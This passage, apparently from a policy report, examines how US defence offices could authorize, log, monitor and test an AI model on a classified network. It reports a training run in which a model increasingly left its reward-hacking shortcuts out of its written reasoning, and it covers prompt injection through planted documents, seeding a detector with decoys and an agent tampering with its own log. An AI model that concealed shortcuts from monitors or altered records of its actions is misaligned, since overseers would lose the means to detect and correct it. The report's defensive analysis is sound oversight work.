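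If this left each analyst with one or two requests a day, they might read them carefully. The headquarters could test this by occasionally sending analysts a fake request, with no real message behind it, that any attentive analyst would refuse, and counting how many approve it.

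## Logging and monitoring a model's behaviour

If an analyst approves a message without reading it, the review prevents nothing, but a record of the approval may later help investigators understand what went wrong. Audit rules for government systems already require records of this kind. These rules work well for databases, where knowing who opened which file is usually enough to establish what happened. With a language model, investigators also need the model's input and output.

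### What an audit record must contain

Open Security Architecture's *AU-03 Content of Audit Records* reproduces a NIST control that requires each audit record to show what type of event occurred, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and which people or programs were involved. In practice, that means recording a timestamp, network addresses, an account name, perhaps a filename, and whether the event succeeded or failed. The control is in NIST's baselines for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems.

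The hypothetical headquarters' original database needed only one log line each time someone opened a report, such as a line recording that a named analyst at workstation 12 opened report 41 at 09:14 on Tuesday. If the report later appeared in a newspaper, investigators could list everyone who had opened it.

The DoD guide recommends 21 audit controls and enhancements for developing AI. Its tables for using and monitoring AI systems contain none from the audit family, although the table for use includes logging of privileged functions. The ordinary control baseline still applies, so a system in use needs audit records, but a program that worked only from the guide's tables could overlook that requirement.

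### What an AI system adds

A log entry recording that the assistant's account opened a particular report can satisfy NIST's control even if it doesn't show what the analyst asked or what the model answered.

Research tools already record much more. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes TRACE, which logs the system prompt, the complete text assembled before each call to the model, every tool definition and tool call, and any changes to the agent's memory and files. A researcher can then read what the agent received instead of guessing from its answer. TRACE also records both the model name the software requested and the one the provider reported, because a provider may change the model behind a name. A headquarters that runs its own copy of a model can identify it more reliably by logging the fingerprint of the weights.

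Approvals need their own log entries. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) quotes a standard from OWASP, a software security organization, that requires logs of security-critical actions to include the approver's identity, the time, the action's parameters and the decision. Without the parameters, an entry such as "approved: send message" could refer to any message. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) points out that the agent often records its own approvals, and distinguishes a logged confirmation from a permission tied to the exact action. The software that displays the invented assistant's request should therefore log the recipient, the text and the analyst's response, and the mail server should refuse any message that differs from the approved one.

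*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) also proposes recording which rights were in force at the time of each call and linking each action to the information it was based on, though it describes these links as the most expensive part to record and search. The hypothetical headquarters would have to rely instead on the search program's list of the passages the model received.

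### Reconstructing a doubtful answer

Suppose an analyst at the hypothetical headquarters asks the assistant when a tanker can sail. The assistant answers that repairs will finish on Thursday. With the analyst's approval, it also messages the logistics team, which sends a fuel barge. On Friday the tanker is still in dock, and the authorizing official wants to know why the assistant was wrong.

| What the investigator needs | Ordinary log | Full log |
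|---|---|---|
| Who asked, and when | Analyst's account, workstation, 09:14 | The same |
| The question | No record | Full text |
| The model | Name of the program | Fingerprint of the weights, version of the system prompt |
| What the model read | Names of three files | The exact passages from those files |
| The answer | No record | Full text |
| The approval | Message sent successfully | Recipient, text, and a click two seconds after the request appeared |

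The investigator learns from the ordinary log that the request came from the analyst's own account and that every step succeeded. One of the three files gives Thursday as the date but attributes it to an unconfirmed source. The model seems to have left out the warning that the source was unconfirmed. But someone might have edited the report since or replaced the model on Wednesday, or the analyst might have asked for the earliest possible date. The investigator can't rule out these explanations using the ordinary log.

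The full log shows that the error came from the search program, not the model. The program cuts long reports into passages of fixed length, and one cut separated the sentence about Thursday from the sentence warning that nobody had confirmed it. The model received only the first sentence and repeated it accurately. Replacing the model would not have fixed the problem, but making the passages overlap probably would. Staff can also search the log for other answers that relied on passages cut in the same way.

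The two-second approval is a separate finding. The analyst could not have opened the cited report in that time, so if the ATO requires analysts to check the source, that requirement is not working.

### Answers that vary between runs

The log has to contain the answer the analyst actually saw, because an investigator who asks the model the same question again may get a different answer. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and the software usually makes a partly random choice among them. Even with the randomness switched off, small differences in the order in which the hardware does its arithmetic can change a word and then everything after it. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the nonprofit MITRE, warns that assessors who are used to conventional systems may miss AI-specific threats, partly because AI systems often behave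 non-deterministically.

Repeated runs are still useful as an experiment. With the stored input and the same weights, staff could run the tanker question 100 times as it was and 100 times with the missing sentence restored. If the assistant answered Thursday without a warning in 95 of the first set and 4 of the second, the missing sentence would almost certainly be the cause. When Anthropic investigates why a model misbehaved, it similarly looks at how nearby runs or a changed set-up affected the behaviour.

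A bad answer that never recurs is harder to interpret. If 100 runs produce no repeat, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, 200 analysts asking questions all day would get many bad answers.

### The model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text is tempting to use as evidence because it reads like an explanation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers log it, including the plans an agent rejected. In OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring*, researchers had one model read the reasoning of another, o3-mini, to catch it cheating on programming tasks. They found that this could be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone, even when the monitor was the weaker model.

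A model may take a shortcut without mentioning it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that put pressure on the model's written reasoning as well as on its results. Over the run, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent, while terms associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in its reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

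A monitor that read only the model's reasoning, and recognized every shortcut mentioned there, would have missed about one in nine shortcuts at the start and more than one in three at the end, when the model's conduct was worse.

Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without that pressure, which is good evidence that the pressure caused the decline. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the percentages can't be applied to a model on SIPRNet. Still, the first figure shows that some shortcuts went unmentioned even at the start.

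An investigator should take any admission of misbehaviour in the model's reasoning seriously, but treat the absence of one as only weak evidence that the model behaved well. An authorizing official could also ask the supplier whether it had penalized the model for what it wrote in its reasoning, because that would make the absence of an admission even weaker evidence.

### Protecting the log

A full log of the invented assistant contains text from Secret reports, so the log is at least Secret. It may be more sensitive than any single report in it, because 200 analysts' questions reveal what the headquarters is worried about. Anyone who can read the whole log can read reports that their own account cannot open. *Authorization Architectures* therefore treats a complete log as a high-value target.

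*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends basing access and retention on each role's needs. At the headquarters, network defenders would usually need only times, accounts and tool names. An investigator who was entitled to see the reports involved could get the full text for one incident. Each log entry would therefore have to carry the labels and access restrictions of its sources.

Storing less text also reduces the risk. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) suggests logging cryptographic hashes of an agent's inputs and outputs instead of the content. An investigator who still has a document can check it against the hash, but can't recover a lost document from the hash. This method suits the reports, as long as the document store keeps every old version and the log gives the position of each passage. It doesn't suit the answers, because the model may never produce the same wording again. Hashes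 also protect short texts poorly, since someone who suspected that an answer was a day of the week could hash all seven names and compare.

The assistant must not be able to change its own log. *Authorization Architectures* reports that NIST's cybersecurity centre has called for logs that agents cannot tamper with. In TRACE, the agent cannot access the logging extension. The headquarters could put a separate program between the assistant and its tools to write every entry, and give the assistant's account no rights over the log. If each entry included a hash of the one before it, an altered entry would no longer match the hash stored in the next.

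Such a chain can reveal later changes to the log, but it can't show that an entry was true when the program wrote it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* notes that an agent's actions may leave no record outside its own log. Where a second record exists, staff should compare the two. If the assistant's log contained 40 messages and the mail server's contained 41, staff would need to explain the difference.

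Storage space is a smaller problem. If each tool call added 100 kilobytes to the log, or roughly 16,000 words, a system making 100,000 calls a day would fill 10 gigabytes a day, and a year's log would fit on one ordinary disk. Logging can still fail, and NIST's catalogue has a control for such failures. If logging failed, the headquarters could have the software disable the assistant's messaging tool until it resumed.

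### When the vendor cannot see the system

The vendor of a commercial AI service can usually watch for attacks and misuse across many customers. Google's report lists monitoring after launch and action against abusive accounts among its safeguards. On a closed network, the vendor receives no such data unless the government provides it or cleared company staff work there. An official who accepts a vendor's commercial safety record as evidence should therefore check how much of that record depended on monitoring that does not extend to the closed network.

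The hypothetical headquarters would have to do this monitoring itself, with less experience and only its own 200 users to learn from. Its contract could require the supplier to report newly discovered attacks. Staff could then search months of stored inputs for the same pattern. They could not do this with an ordinary log, because it would not contain the text that reached the model.

Sending information back to the vendor is harder. A monthly message with fixed fields for the model version, the number of failed tool calls and the number of blocked messages would suit a cross-domain filter. Even these counts could reveal a sudden rise in activity, which might show that an operation was coming. The headquarters could report rates instead of totals, but the vendor would then learn that something had failed without learning why.

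### A thousand alerts to find nine

Nobody can read every entry in a full log, so monitoring depends on software that flags suspicious ones. Suppose the hypothetical assistant makes 100,000 tool calls a day, mostly to search and open files, and 10 are harmful. Suppose also that the software catches 90 percent of harmful calls and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones.

real alerts = 0.90 × 10 = 9

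false alerts = 0.01 × 99,990 ≈ 1,000

Only 9 of about 1,009 alerts are real, although a detector with these rates sounds accurate. Checking them all at five minutes each would take 84 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than ten people. Reviewers would also be prone to the same fatigue as analysts who face too many approval requests.

Lowering the false alarm rate would help far more than catching more of the harmful calls. Catching every harmful call would add only one real alert, whereas cutting the false alarm rate from 1 percent to 0.01 percent would leave staff with about 19 alerts a day, roughly half of them real.

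The headquarters could also check only the calls that send or change something. If 2,000 of the 100,000 calls did so, and all 10 harmful calls were among them, the original detector would produce 9 real alerts and about 20 false ones, which two people could handle. However, nobody would notice the assistant collecting restricted reports until it tried to send them somewhere. Comparing a whole session with a behavioural baseline, a measured record of the system's normal behaviour, might catch some of those cases.

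The detector also misses one harmful call a day, and staff have no easy way to find it. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged calls would have about a 1 percent chance of including it. Staff could better measure the catch rate by running their own harmful calls on a test copy and counting the alerts. They have to keep testing this way after launch, especially where continued approval depends on monitoring.

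An opponent can increase the number of false alerts by seeding hundreds of documents with harmless text that resembles an attack. These alerts would hide the real one. If the detector is itself a language model, the planted text might also contain instructions to ignore what follows.

### What hardware attestation proves

A log can be trusted only if the computer that writes it can be trusted. In a Federal News Network commentary, Anand Kashyap, who heads the security company Fortanix, argues that isolating a network does not guarantee this. Data sits unencrypted in memory while a model runs, so an administrator, or a thief using an administrator's login, can often read whatever the AI system is processing.

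Many modern processors can run software in a trusted execution environment, an isolated area whose memory stays encrypted during use. Hardware attestation checks what is running there. The chip calculates hashes of the firmware and software as they load, then signs a report of them with a key embedded in the chip. A separate computer checks the signature and compares the hashes with an approved list. It releases the key that decrypts the model or the documents only if the hashes match.

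For the invented assistant, this could prove that a genuine chip had loaded the approved search program, logging program and system prompt. It would also prove which weights were in use if the measured files included them. Kashyap considers this a much stronger basis for an authorization decision than a policy document. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but he is right on this narrow question because a signed measurement from the running machine is better evidence than a year-old statement that staff had installed the right version.

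The proof still depends on the chip's design and on the secrecy of its key. Kashyap says nobody can forge the report at the software level, which leaves physical attacks on the hardware. The encryption that stops a dishonest administrator from reading the model's inputs and outputs also stops any monitoring tool outside the protected area from reading them. The logging program therefore has to run inside the area, and the headquarters has to include it in the measurement.

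Attestation would not have helped in the tanker case. Every hash would have matched, because the approved search program cut the report as designed and the approved model repeated what it received. The hashes would also have matched if a document had hijacked the assistant, since prompt injection does not change the software.

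## The argument that static frameworks fit changing models poorly

Many critics of the RMF think it is a mistake to tie an approval to one version of the software, even if hardware attestation can prove that a machine still runs that version. Katie Arrington, then the Pentagon's acting chief information officer, complained that an ATO captures software at one moment, though the software changes with every patch. "Everything is like a snapshot in time," she said, in remarks that Carroll quotes. When the Pentagon announced a successor to the RMF in September 2025, it called the RMF "overly reliant on static checklists and manual processes", according to Breaking Defense's *DoD issues replacement for risk management framework*.

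Arrington was talking about software in general. Applied to AI systems, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The evidence behind an ATO comes from one period of assessment.
2. That evidence is valid only while the system stays the same in the ways that affect its security.
3. AI systems keep changing in ways that affect their security.
4. Officials take longer to review a system than the system takes to change.
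5. Therefore, either approvals stay in force after their evidence has gone out of date, or useful systems sit idle until someone reviews them again.

In Carroll's hypothetical drone program, operators in the field need software fixes soon after the ATO arrives. The program manager can install the fixes at once and argue later that the change was not "significant", or wait months for the official to review them while the operators use a system with known faults.

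The conclusion follows from the premises unless an official approves a procedure for making changes instead of a particular version, which is the idea behind continuous authorization. Some of the premises are stronger than others.

### Monitoring on paper and in practice

Under the rules, an official who grants an ATO should receive new evidence for as long as the system runs. The RMF requires staff to keep monitoring a system after approval, and NIST expects each organization to tailor its controls. The DoD guide on AI, which came out two months before the Pentagon announced the RMF's successor, is an attempt at that tailoring.

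The fault may lie in how organizations apply the framework, since they rarely monitor systems as required. Carroll says programs often lack the staff, compliance auditors and automated tools they need. Another obstacle is that the teams who watch for attacks often want administrator rights over applications they don't fully understand, and with those rights they could cause the outages they are supposed to prevent.

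If the problem is how staff apply the framework, the same staff may produce the same snapshots under a new one. Georgianna Shea of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Breaking Defense that the successor looked like a "rearranging of current processes under a new name".

But the rules are partly at fault. Organizations have mostly failed to meet the monitoring requirement for more than a decade, so it was probably never realistic for the staff they have. Even perfect compliance would not be enough for language models, because the yearly review of controls can miss drift. At the hypothetical headquarters, the first premise describes poor practice in the case of the original database, and also a weakness in the rules in the case of the assistant.

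### How evidence goes out of date

A change to a system rarely invalidates the whole authorization package. If the hypothetical headquarters replaces the assistant's model, most of the evidence for the controls the assistant inherits from the platform remains valid. But the test in which the old model followed planted instructions in 6 of 100 attempts would provide almost no evidence about the new one.

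Federal News Network's commentary *Securing AI in federal and defense missions* (2026) also partly defends the existing procedure. It argues that the infrastructure under an AI service resembles that of any other high-value system, so the usual ATO process suits it. AI differs most in how it handles data, because software that retrieves documents for a model can ignore their classification. On this view, officials could keep most of the RMF and focus new effort on a small part of the package. However, that part contains most of what an official needs to know about the model.

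The second premise also overstates the value of old evidence, which can become outdated even if nobody changes the system. For example, when CAISI and its British partner wrote better hijacking attacks for one version of Claude, the earlier results became a poor measure of the unchanged model's risk.

### Freezing the model

An AI system doesn't have to change every time its supplier releases a new model. A headquarters that holds its own copy of a model can keep the weights unchanged for as long as it likes. One that rents a model can ask the vendor to commit by contract to a particular version, a practice called pinning. The hypothetical assistant's weights could still match the approved fingerprint on the last day of a three-year ATO.

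A system with frozen weights still changes, because analysts find new tasks, administrators add tools, and new reports arrive every day. The headquarters could also freeze the system prompt and the list of tools, but an assistant that never received new reports would soon be useless. Attackers would also have three years to study the same model.

A frozen model also falls behind newer ones. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a report for the Australian government, notes that the abilities of AI agents have risen rapidly since late 2024, particularly in software engineering. Analysts who had to use a three-year-old model would miss most of that improvement.

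In the Department of War's AI strategy, a memorandum dated 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old". He ordered the department's AI office to arrange for vendors' latest models to be in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. The third premise therefore holds for the Pentagon's AI systems largely because the Pentagon wants them to change. A program with less need for the newest model could still avoid much of the problem by staying on a fixed, older version.

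### What the evidence on delay can support

The fourth premise compares how fast models change with how fast the government reviews them. Only the speed of change is easy to measure, because suppliers announce their releases publicly but the government publishes no comparable record of its authorizations.

Carroll's study for Georgetown, published in August 2026, is the most thorough public attempt to explain the delays. Carroll, a major in the Department of the Air Force and former Space Force fellow, searched public and internal government sources for data on how long authorizations take, but found no benchmark for the whole process or any stage of it. Carroll therefore relied on official documents, academic papers, congressional testimony, news reports and the experience of officials, program managers and contractors. The study's breakdown of where the time goes is an illustration based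 on their accounts, and Carroll warns readers not to treat it as a measurement.

People also measure authorization time from different starting points. Program managers count from the contract award, authorizing officials from the arrival of a complete package, and contractors from the day they receive clear requirements. For the same system, a program manager could accurately report 18 months and an authorizing official three months.

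The study's only set of figures comes from the cybersecurity firm whose 20 projects took up to 36 months. That is the longest time, not the average, and the firm's clients may have had unusually difficult systems. The survey's evidence on causes is more useful. Unclear or inaccessible official expectations were a contributing factor in every project that lasted more than a year.

Many of those expectations are unwritten. Carroll reports that authorizing officials usually care most about a subset of the controls but rarely document which ones. Some want every applicable control in place before they sign, while others accept a short list of critical controls. Even blank forms sometimes carry a marking that restricts who may see them.

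This weakens contracts. In 2021 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed five weapons programs and found that three had awarded contracts without cybersecurity process requirements. Contractors told the auditors that phrases such as "comply with the RMF" did not give them enough information about what the government wanted. The sample is small, but the auditors were not selling a product or seeking an ATO.

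Contractors cause delays too. In a 2024 audit of the government's programme for approving unclassified cloud services, agencies reported that suppliers often lacked complete documentation. Carroll notes that the cause could be negligence, a confusing process or unexplained requirements, and that it is hard to tell which.

Congress has begun to change the incentive to delay. The defence authorization act for fiscal 2026 sets time limits for the Pentagon's decisions, requires written reasons when officials miss those limits, and creates an appeals procedure. The department must also report regularly to Congress on its ATO decisions, which might produce some of the missing data. The act does not apply to the intelligence officials who authorize systems that hold SCI.

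### Newcomers and replacements

The replacement of Claude is the best counterexample to the fourth premise. The Pentagon says it moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work to other models within roughly six months, much faster than the slowest of the 20 projects.

The two cases involve different kinds of review. Carroll finds that nearly every claim of a dramatically fast ATO comes from a program that already had an authorized system, automated tools and a working relationship with its authorizing official. Claude's replacements probably had the same advantages on Palantir's platform. A newcomer without a platform or a contact in the official's office would have much more work to do. The fourth premise is therefore more convincing for new systems than for new models on approved systems.

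Six months is still slow compared with the supply of new models. Suppose the hypothetical headquarters takes R months to review a model and its supplier releases a new one every D months. Staff review one model at a time and always choose the newest. A model could be up to D months old when its review starts. It waits R months for approval, then serves for another R months while staff review its successor:

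greatest age of the model in use = 2R + D

If a review took six months and a new model were released every two months, analysts would be using a model between 6 and 14 months old. With a one-month review, the model would be between one and four months old. A long review adds to the model's age twice, because analysts wait for the model to be approved and then keep using it while its replacement is reviewed.

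The headquarters could also start reviewing every model as soon as it came out. The greatest age would then be R + D, or eight months with a six-month review, but assessors would always have three reviews under way. For an office with few staff, that may be no easier than finishing each review sooner.

### The wait for ChatGPT

The public record is clearer for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI portal, which opened on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini as its only model. OpenAI announced on 9 February 2026 that ChatGPT would join the portal, and it became available there 203 days later, on 31 August.

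The Pentagon's February announcement gave no date for ChatGPT, so the Pentagon did not miss a deadline of its own, according to a news report on the site of JTNC, a military networking office. On 16 June, OpenAI's Mohammed Husain predicted that ChatGPT would be live within weeks, according to Nextgov's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’* (2026), but it launched about eight weeks later than he expected. Grok, which Pentagon leaders had promised for "early 2026", reached the portal the same day.

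Nextgov reported that federal agencies had been using ChatGPT since at least January 2025. The Pentagon wanted a separate version for sensitive data, though, and a former defence official who had taken part in such tests told Tucker that preparing one was "arduous". Staff had to find computing power, track users and their security conditions, compile the data the model would use and anticipate users' requests. While DISA built this environment, the NSA looked for ways an attacker might get in or the model might get out.

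Nobody has published how the 203 days were divided among building, testing and waiting for a signature, so the delay fits the claim that review is too slow but can't prove it. The delay also occurred below the classified level, where a Secret system's additional requirements don't apply. It was nearly seven times as long as Hegseth's 30-day target, but that target counts from a model's public release, and much of the work on ChatGPT was for its first installation. The time its next version takes to reach the portal will be a fairer test.

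### Slow reviews and irrelevant evidence

Critics often complain both that review takes too long and that it examines the wrong things, but fixing one problem would not necessarily fix the other.

Suppose the invented assistant's authorizing official takes a year to read about firewalls, login rules and backups, and new staff and better forms cut this to a month. The analysts get their assistant 11 months sooner, but the official still doesn't know how often a planted instruction could hijack it. Finding out requires different tests and an assessor who understands the results, which could make the review longer at first.

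Carroll's evidence also supports the second complaint. Some assessors struggle even with containers, a standard way of packaging software so it runs the same on any machine. The skills needed to complete an RMF package have little in common with those needed to judge a model's training data. Carroll calls the result "compliance theater", in which assessors finish the checklist without identifying the risks.

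Guidance written for AI does not fill this gap. *R-BED* (2026), a proposal for evaluating AI systems, covers two widely used documents, an international standard for managing AI and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide separate from the RMF used for ATOs. Both define what an organization should achieve, but not the "evidence procedure that connects a test to an authorization". The RMF does connect evidence to an authorization, but most of its evidence concerns ordinary security controls. A headquarters that used both NIST frameworks would have little to connect the goals for its model to the procedure for authorizing its servers.

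US banking regulators share the Pentagon's difficulty. In their guidance, they have long expected banks to validate their models before use and monitor them afterwards. *R-BED* notes that when the regulators replaced that guidance in April 2026, they excluded generative AI and AI agents from the new version.

Poor evidence can also cause delay. Reid and colleagues describe how advance assessment fails for general-purpose agents because it depends on a complete list of what the agent will do. Assessors who can't get such a list withhold approval. The authorizing official for the invented assistant might keep asking for documents because none of them contains the information needed to decide. In that case, a relevant test could shorten the review even though it added work.

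### The case for taking longer

Hegseth's memorandum lists ATOs among the "blockers" that the Pentagon must eliminate, and creates a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by law. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how closely a model's behaviour matches what people intend. There are good reasons to doubt that this is true on a classified network.

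A leak can do more lasting harm than a delay. If the hypothetical assistant reaches analysts six months late, they lose six months of its help, but if it exposes an informant, nobody can make the name secret again, and the informant may be killed. The Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory body, has proposed skipping assessment before launch and holding suppliers financially liable if something goes wrong. A fine could not repair the damage from an unchecked system, and even Carroll, who wants much faster approvals, rejects the proposal.

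The people who want a system quickly also bear only part of its risk. The headquarters gets all the benefit of its assistant, but a breach could harm everyone with data on SIPRNet. The authorizing official is one of the few people in the process whose job is to consider those others. The official has the most influence before signing, because threatening to switch off a system is much harder once soldiers depend on it. In Carroll's drone example, users see security features as a nuisance and the vendor resists an expensive redesign, so the official insists on every control in advance for fear that the program will add none later.

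Some faults take months to discover, as the break-ins by Anthropic's models did. A review limited to 30 days could have ended long before anyone knew about them. An official who takes longer can learn from other organizations' accidents before putting the same model on a network with Secret data.

Relaxing the old standards could also hide risks. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI developers define safety more loosely than established military practice does, and that officials may therefore approve systems with only "a veneer of safety." According to the paper, applying the established standards would easily have revealed the risks in the military's early trials of large AI models. If that is right, the Pentagon's problem is making too many exceptions for AI rather than having outdated rules.

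All this justifies a longer review only if the extra time reduces the risk. Suppose each month without the hypothetical assistant does the headquarters 1 unit of harm, and a serious breach would do 500. Six more months of review would do 6 units of harm. If the extra review lowered the chance of a breach from 3 to 1 percent, it would prevent an average of 10 units and be worth the wait. If assessors spent the six months on irrelevant documents and lowered the chance only to 2.9 percent, they would prevent an average of half a unit. Nobody knows the real figures, but the example shows why the value of a longer review depends on what the reviewers examine.

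During much of the delay that Carroll describes, nobody is examining the system. In the drone example, the program manager spends months looking for an official and getting access to forms. The assessor then has one or two weeks to inspect the system, after which the package waits in a queue for months. An official can defend the inspection on security grounds, but most of the waiting does not help find faults.

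Waiting for approval can also make systems less secure. An Amazon Web Services employee told Carroll that the length of the ATO process can keep the company from offering its more secure designs on its Secret and Top Secret clouds. Carroll also quotes a former intelligence officer who believes that civilians died while fixes for known software problems awaited approval. The officer's account gives no verifiable details, so it is weak evidence about those deaths. But people do have to keep using the faulty version while a fix is delayed, and an official who delays the fix accepts that version's risk for longer, usually without a written decision to do so.

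## Mission-specific testing as evidence for authorization

Assessors can make better use of the review period through mission-specific testing, which tests the model with the tasks, data, users and threats expected in the particular use a program wants approved. For the hypothetical assistant, that means questions from intelligence analysts about Secret reports, including reports that an adversary may have written.

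### What other tests measure

Vulnerability scans cover only the software around a model, and penetration testers, who try to break into a system, may miss faults in the model itself. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a testing team that looks only for familiar flaws in an application and never checks whether slightly altered input could mislead the model. A safety board might approve a robot's mechanical parts without realizing that a doctored sensor reading could make the robot move dangerously. Each group approves the part it reviewed, and neither catches the weakness that falls between the two reviews.

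Public benchmarks test the model on fixed sets of tasks that anyone can run, which makes them useful for comparing products. But someone else chose the tasks, and a model could do very well on a public mathematics test and still drop the word "unconfirmed" from a summary. The questions may also have ended up in the model's training data. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from a London defence think tank, notes that AI companies acknowledge the limits of their own evaluations. Many evaluations use harmless stand-ins for the real task, and the scores depend on the software around the model.

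An official also cannot rely on the supplier's tests alone. In March 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *What exactly does “all lawful use” of AI mean?* argued that AI companies did not yet have mature ways to test their models for high-stakes national security work. The federation's *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes that the Pentagon run its own tests of mission-specific abilities and repeat them after it buys a model.

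### Government testing before a model's release

The government does test some new models, but for a different purpose. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days from 2 June to set up a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber abilities. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence.

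The administration finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline but did not disclose its contents or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders did not know, among other things, which models it covers. The administration has declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

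Companies may have less choice than the word "voluntary" suggests. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both models for all customers. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), also by Conner, treats these events as proof of a licensing system. The Center is an advocacy group critical of the administration, but OpenAI publicly confirmed the request.

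Even with full access to the results, the invented assistant's authorizing official would still have most of the same questions. A benchmark of hacking ability helps show how much damage the assistant could do if someone hijacked it on SIPRNet. But it provides no evidence about whether the assistant answers questions accurately or keeps an informant's report from the logistics team. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues for independent assessment and published criteria under the order. Those changes would make the results easier to trust but no more relevant to analysts' work.

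### A test for the invented assistant

Suppose the headquarters wants approval for the version of its assistant that can search shared folders and send messages. Staff first collect questions from the past three months of analysts' work, in proportion to how often each kind comes up. They add some that the reports cannot answer, to test whether the assistant indicates this or makes up an answer. Two analysts who know the subject agree on the correct answers and mark any warnings that an answer must include.

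The test uses copies of real reports, including some that are badly scanned or contradict each other. These copies are still Secret, so staff run the test on a separate machine approved for Secret data. Each trial runs through the whole system because the fault may lie outside the model, as in the tanker example.

Someone who did not build the assistant writes the hostile inputs, tailoring them to it. A published list of attacks would be easier to use, but CAISI's tests showed that it could badly understate the risk.

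| Test | Trials | What counts as a failure | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from analysts' work | 300 | A wrong answer or a missing warning | 8 failures or fewer |
| Planted instructions | 300 | A message or disclosure the analyst did not request | No failures |
| Questions that draw on both restricted and open reports | 3,000 | Restricted information reaches someone not entitled to it | No failures |

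These invented pass marks differ because analysts can often correct a wrong answer but can't undo a disclosure. The second test also measures the behavior of the whole system, so the assistant could pass even if the model sometimes follows planted instructions, as long as the software blocks every resulting message.

The headquarters and the authorizing official should agree on the pass marks before anyone sees the results, because a team that already knows its assistant failed 11 times will find reasons to accept that number. The official could then write the marks into the authorization to operate (ATO), making someone clearly responsible for the error rate.

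Analysts should also take part in the test, because the headquarters needs to know how well they work with the assistant. Staff could give 20 analysts answers that contain deliberate errors and count how many errors they catch at their normal working speed. If the analysts miss most of the errors, the requirement to check sources offers little protection, and the test should allow fewer wrong answers from the assistant.

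The ATO should also include conditions for withdrawal. After one confirmed disclosure of restricted information, staff might have to switch off the messaging tool that day. For ordinary mistakes, staff could test 100 new questions each month and suspend the assistant if it fails more than 5. At a true failure rate of 2 percent, this rule would cause a false alarm in about 1.5 percent of months. If the rate rose to 10 percent, the rule would lead to suspension in the first month 94 percent of the time. But if the rate rose to 5 percent, the assistant would still pass in about six months out of ten, so staff should also add up the results over several months. Analysts would need to keep the old search page. Otherwise, suspending the assistant would stop their work, and the official would be reluctant to suspend it.

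### What a clean result supports

Suppose the assistant gets through 300 trials without a failure. This does not mean that it never fails. If its true failure rate is p, and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean result in n trials is:

chance of no failures = (1 − p)ⁿ

If a system fails on 1 percent of questions, the chance that it answers 300 without a failure is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 percent. Testers who see no failures in 300 trials can therefore be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below about 1 percent. For other numbers of trials without a failure, the upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

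| Trials with no failures | Failure rate is probably below | Failures this still allows in 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 percent | 300 |
| 300 | 1 percent | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1 percent | 10 |

If each of the hypothetical headquarters' 200 analysts asked 10 questions a day, they would ask 10,000 in a working week. Finding no failures in 300 trials would still be consistent with 100 failures in that week. That may be tolerable if the failures are clumsy summaries, but disastrous if they reveal informants. A single failure in the 300 trials would raise the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1.6 percent.

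Larger samples take more work, mainly because someone has to judge the answers. At five minutes each, 300 answers take 25 hours and 3,000 take 250, or more than six weeks for one person. The test for restricted information is easier to automate if staff put a unique made-up fact in each restricted report, so that software can check whether that fact reaches the wrong person. A second language model could judge the ordinary answers, but it would make mistakes. If it detected only half of the failures, finding none in 300 trials would support an upper bound on the failure rate of about 2 percent instead of 1 percent.

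The arithmetic also depends on the trials being independent. Suppose staff write 10 questions about each of 30 reports. If the assistant handles some types of report badly, it may fail all 10 questions about one of them. In the worst case, the 300 trials contain only as much information as 30 independent ones, and the bound rises to almost 10 percent. Staff should therefore use as many different reports as they can, even if this means asking fewer questions about each.

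Even a correct bound can be misleading for hostile inputs, because attackers, unlike analysts, choose their inputs to make the assistant fail. If each planted document had an independent 1 percent chance of success, an attacker who planted 100 would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who found one that worked could use it again. The hostile test's result therefore describes the attacks testers tried, and an official should not read it as the chance that a future attack will fail.

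### Why a new version needs a new test

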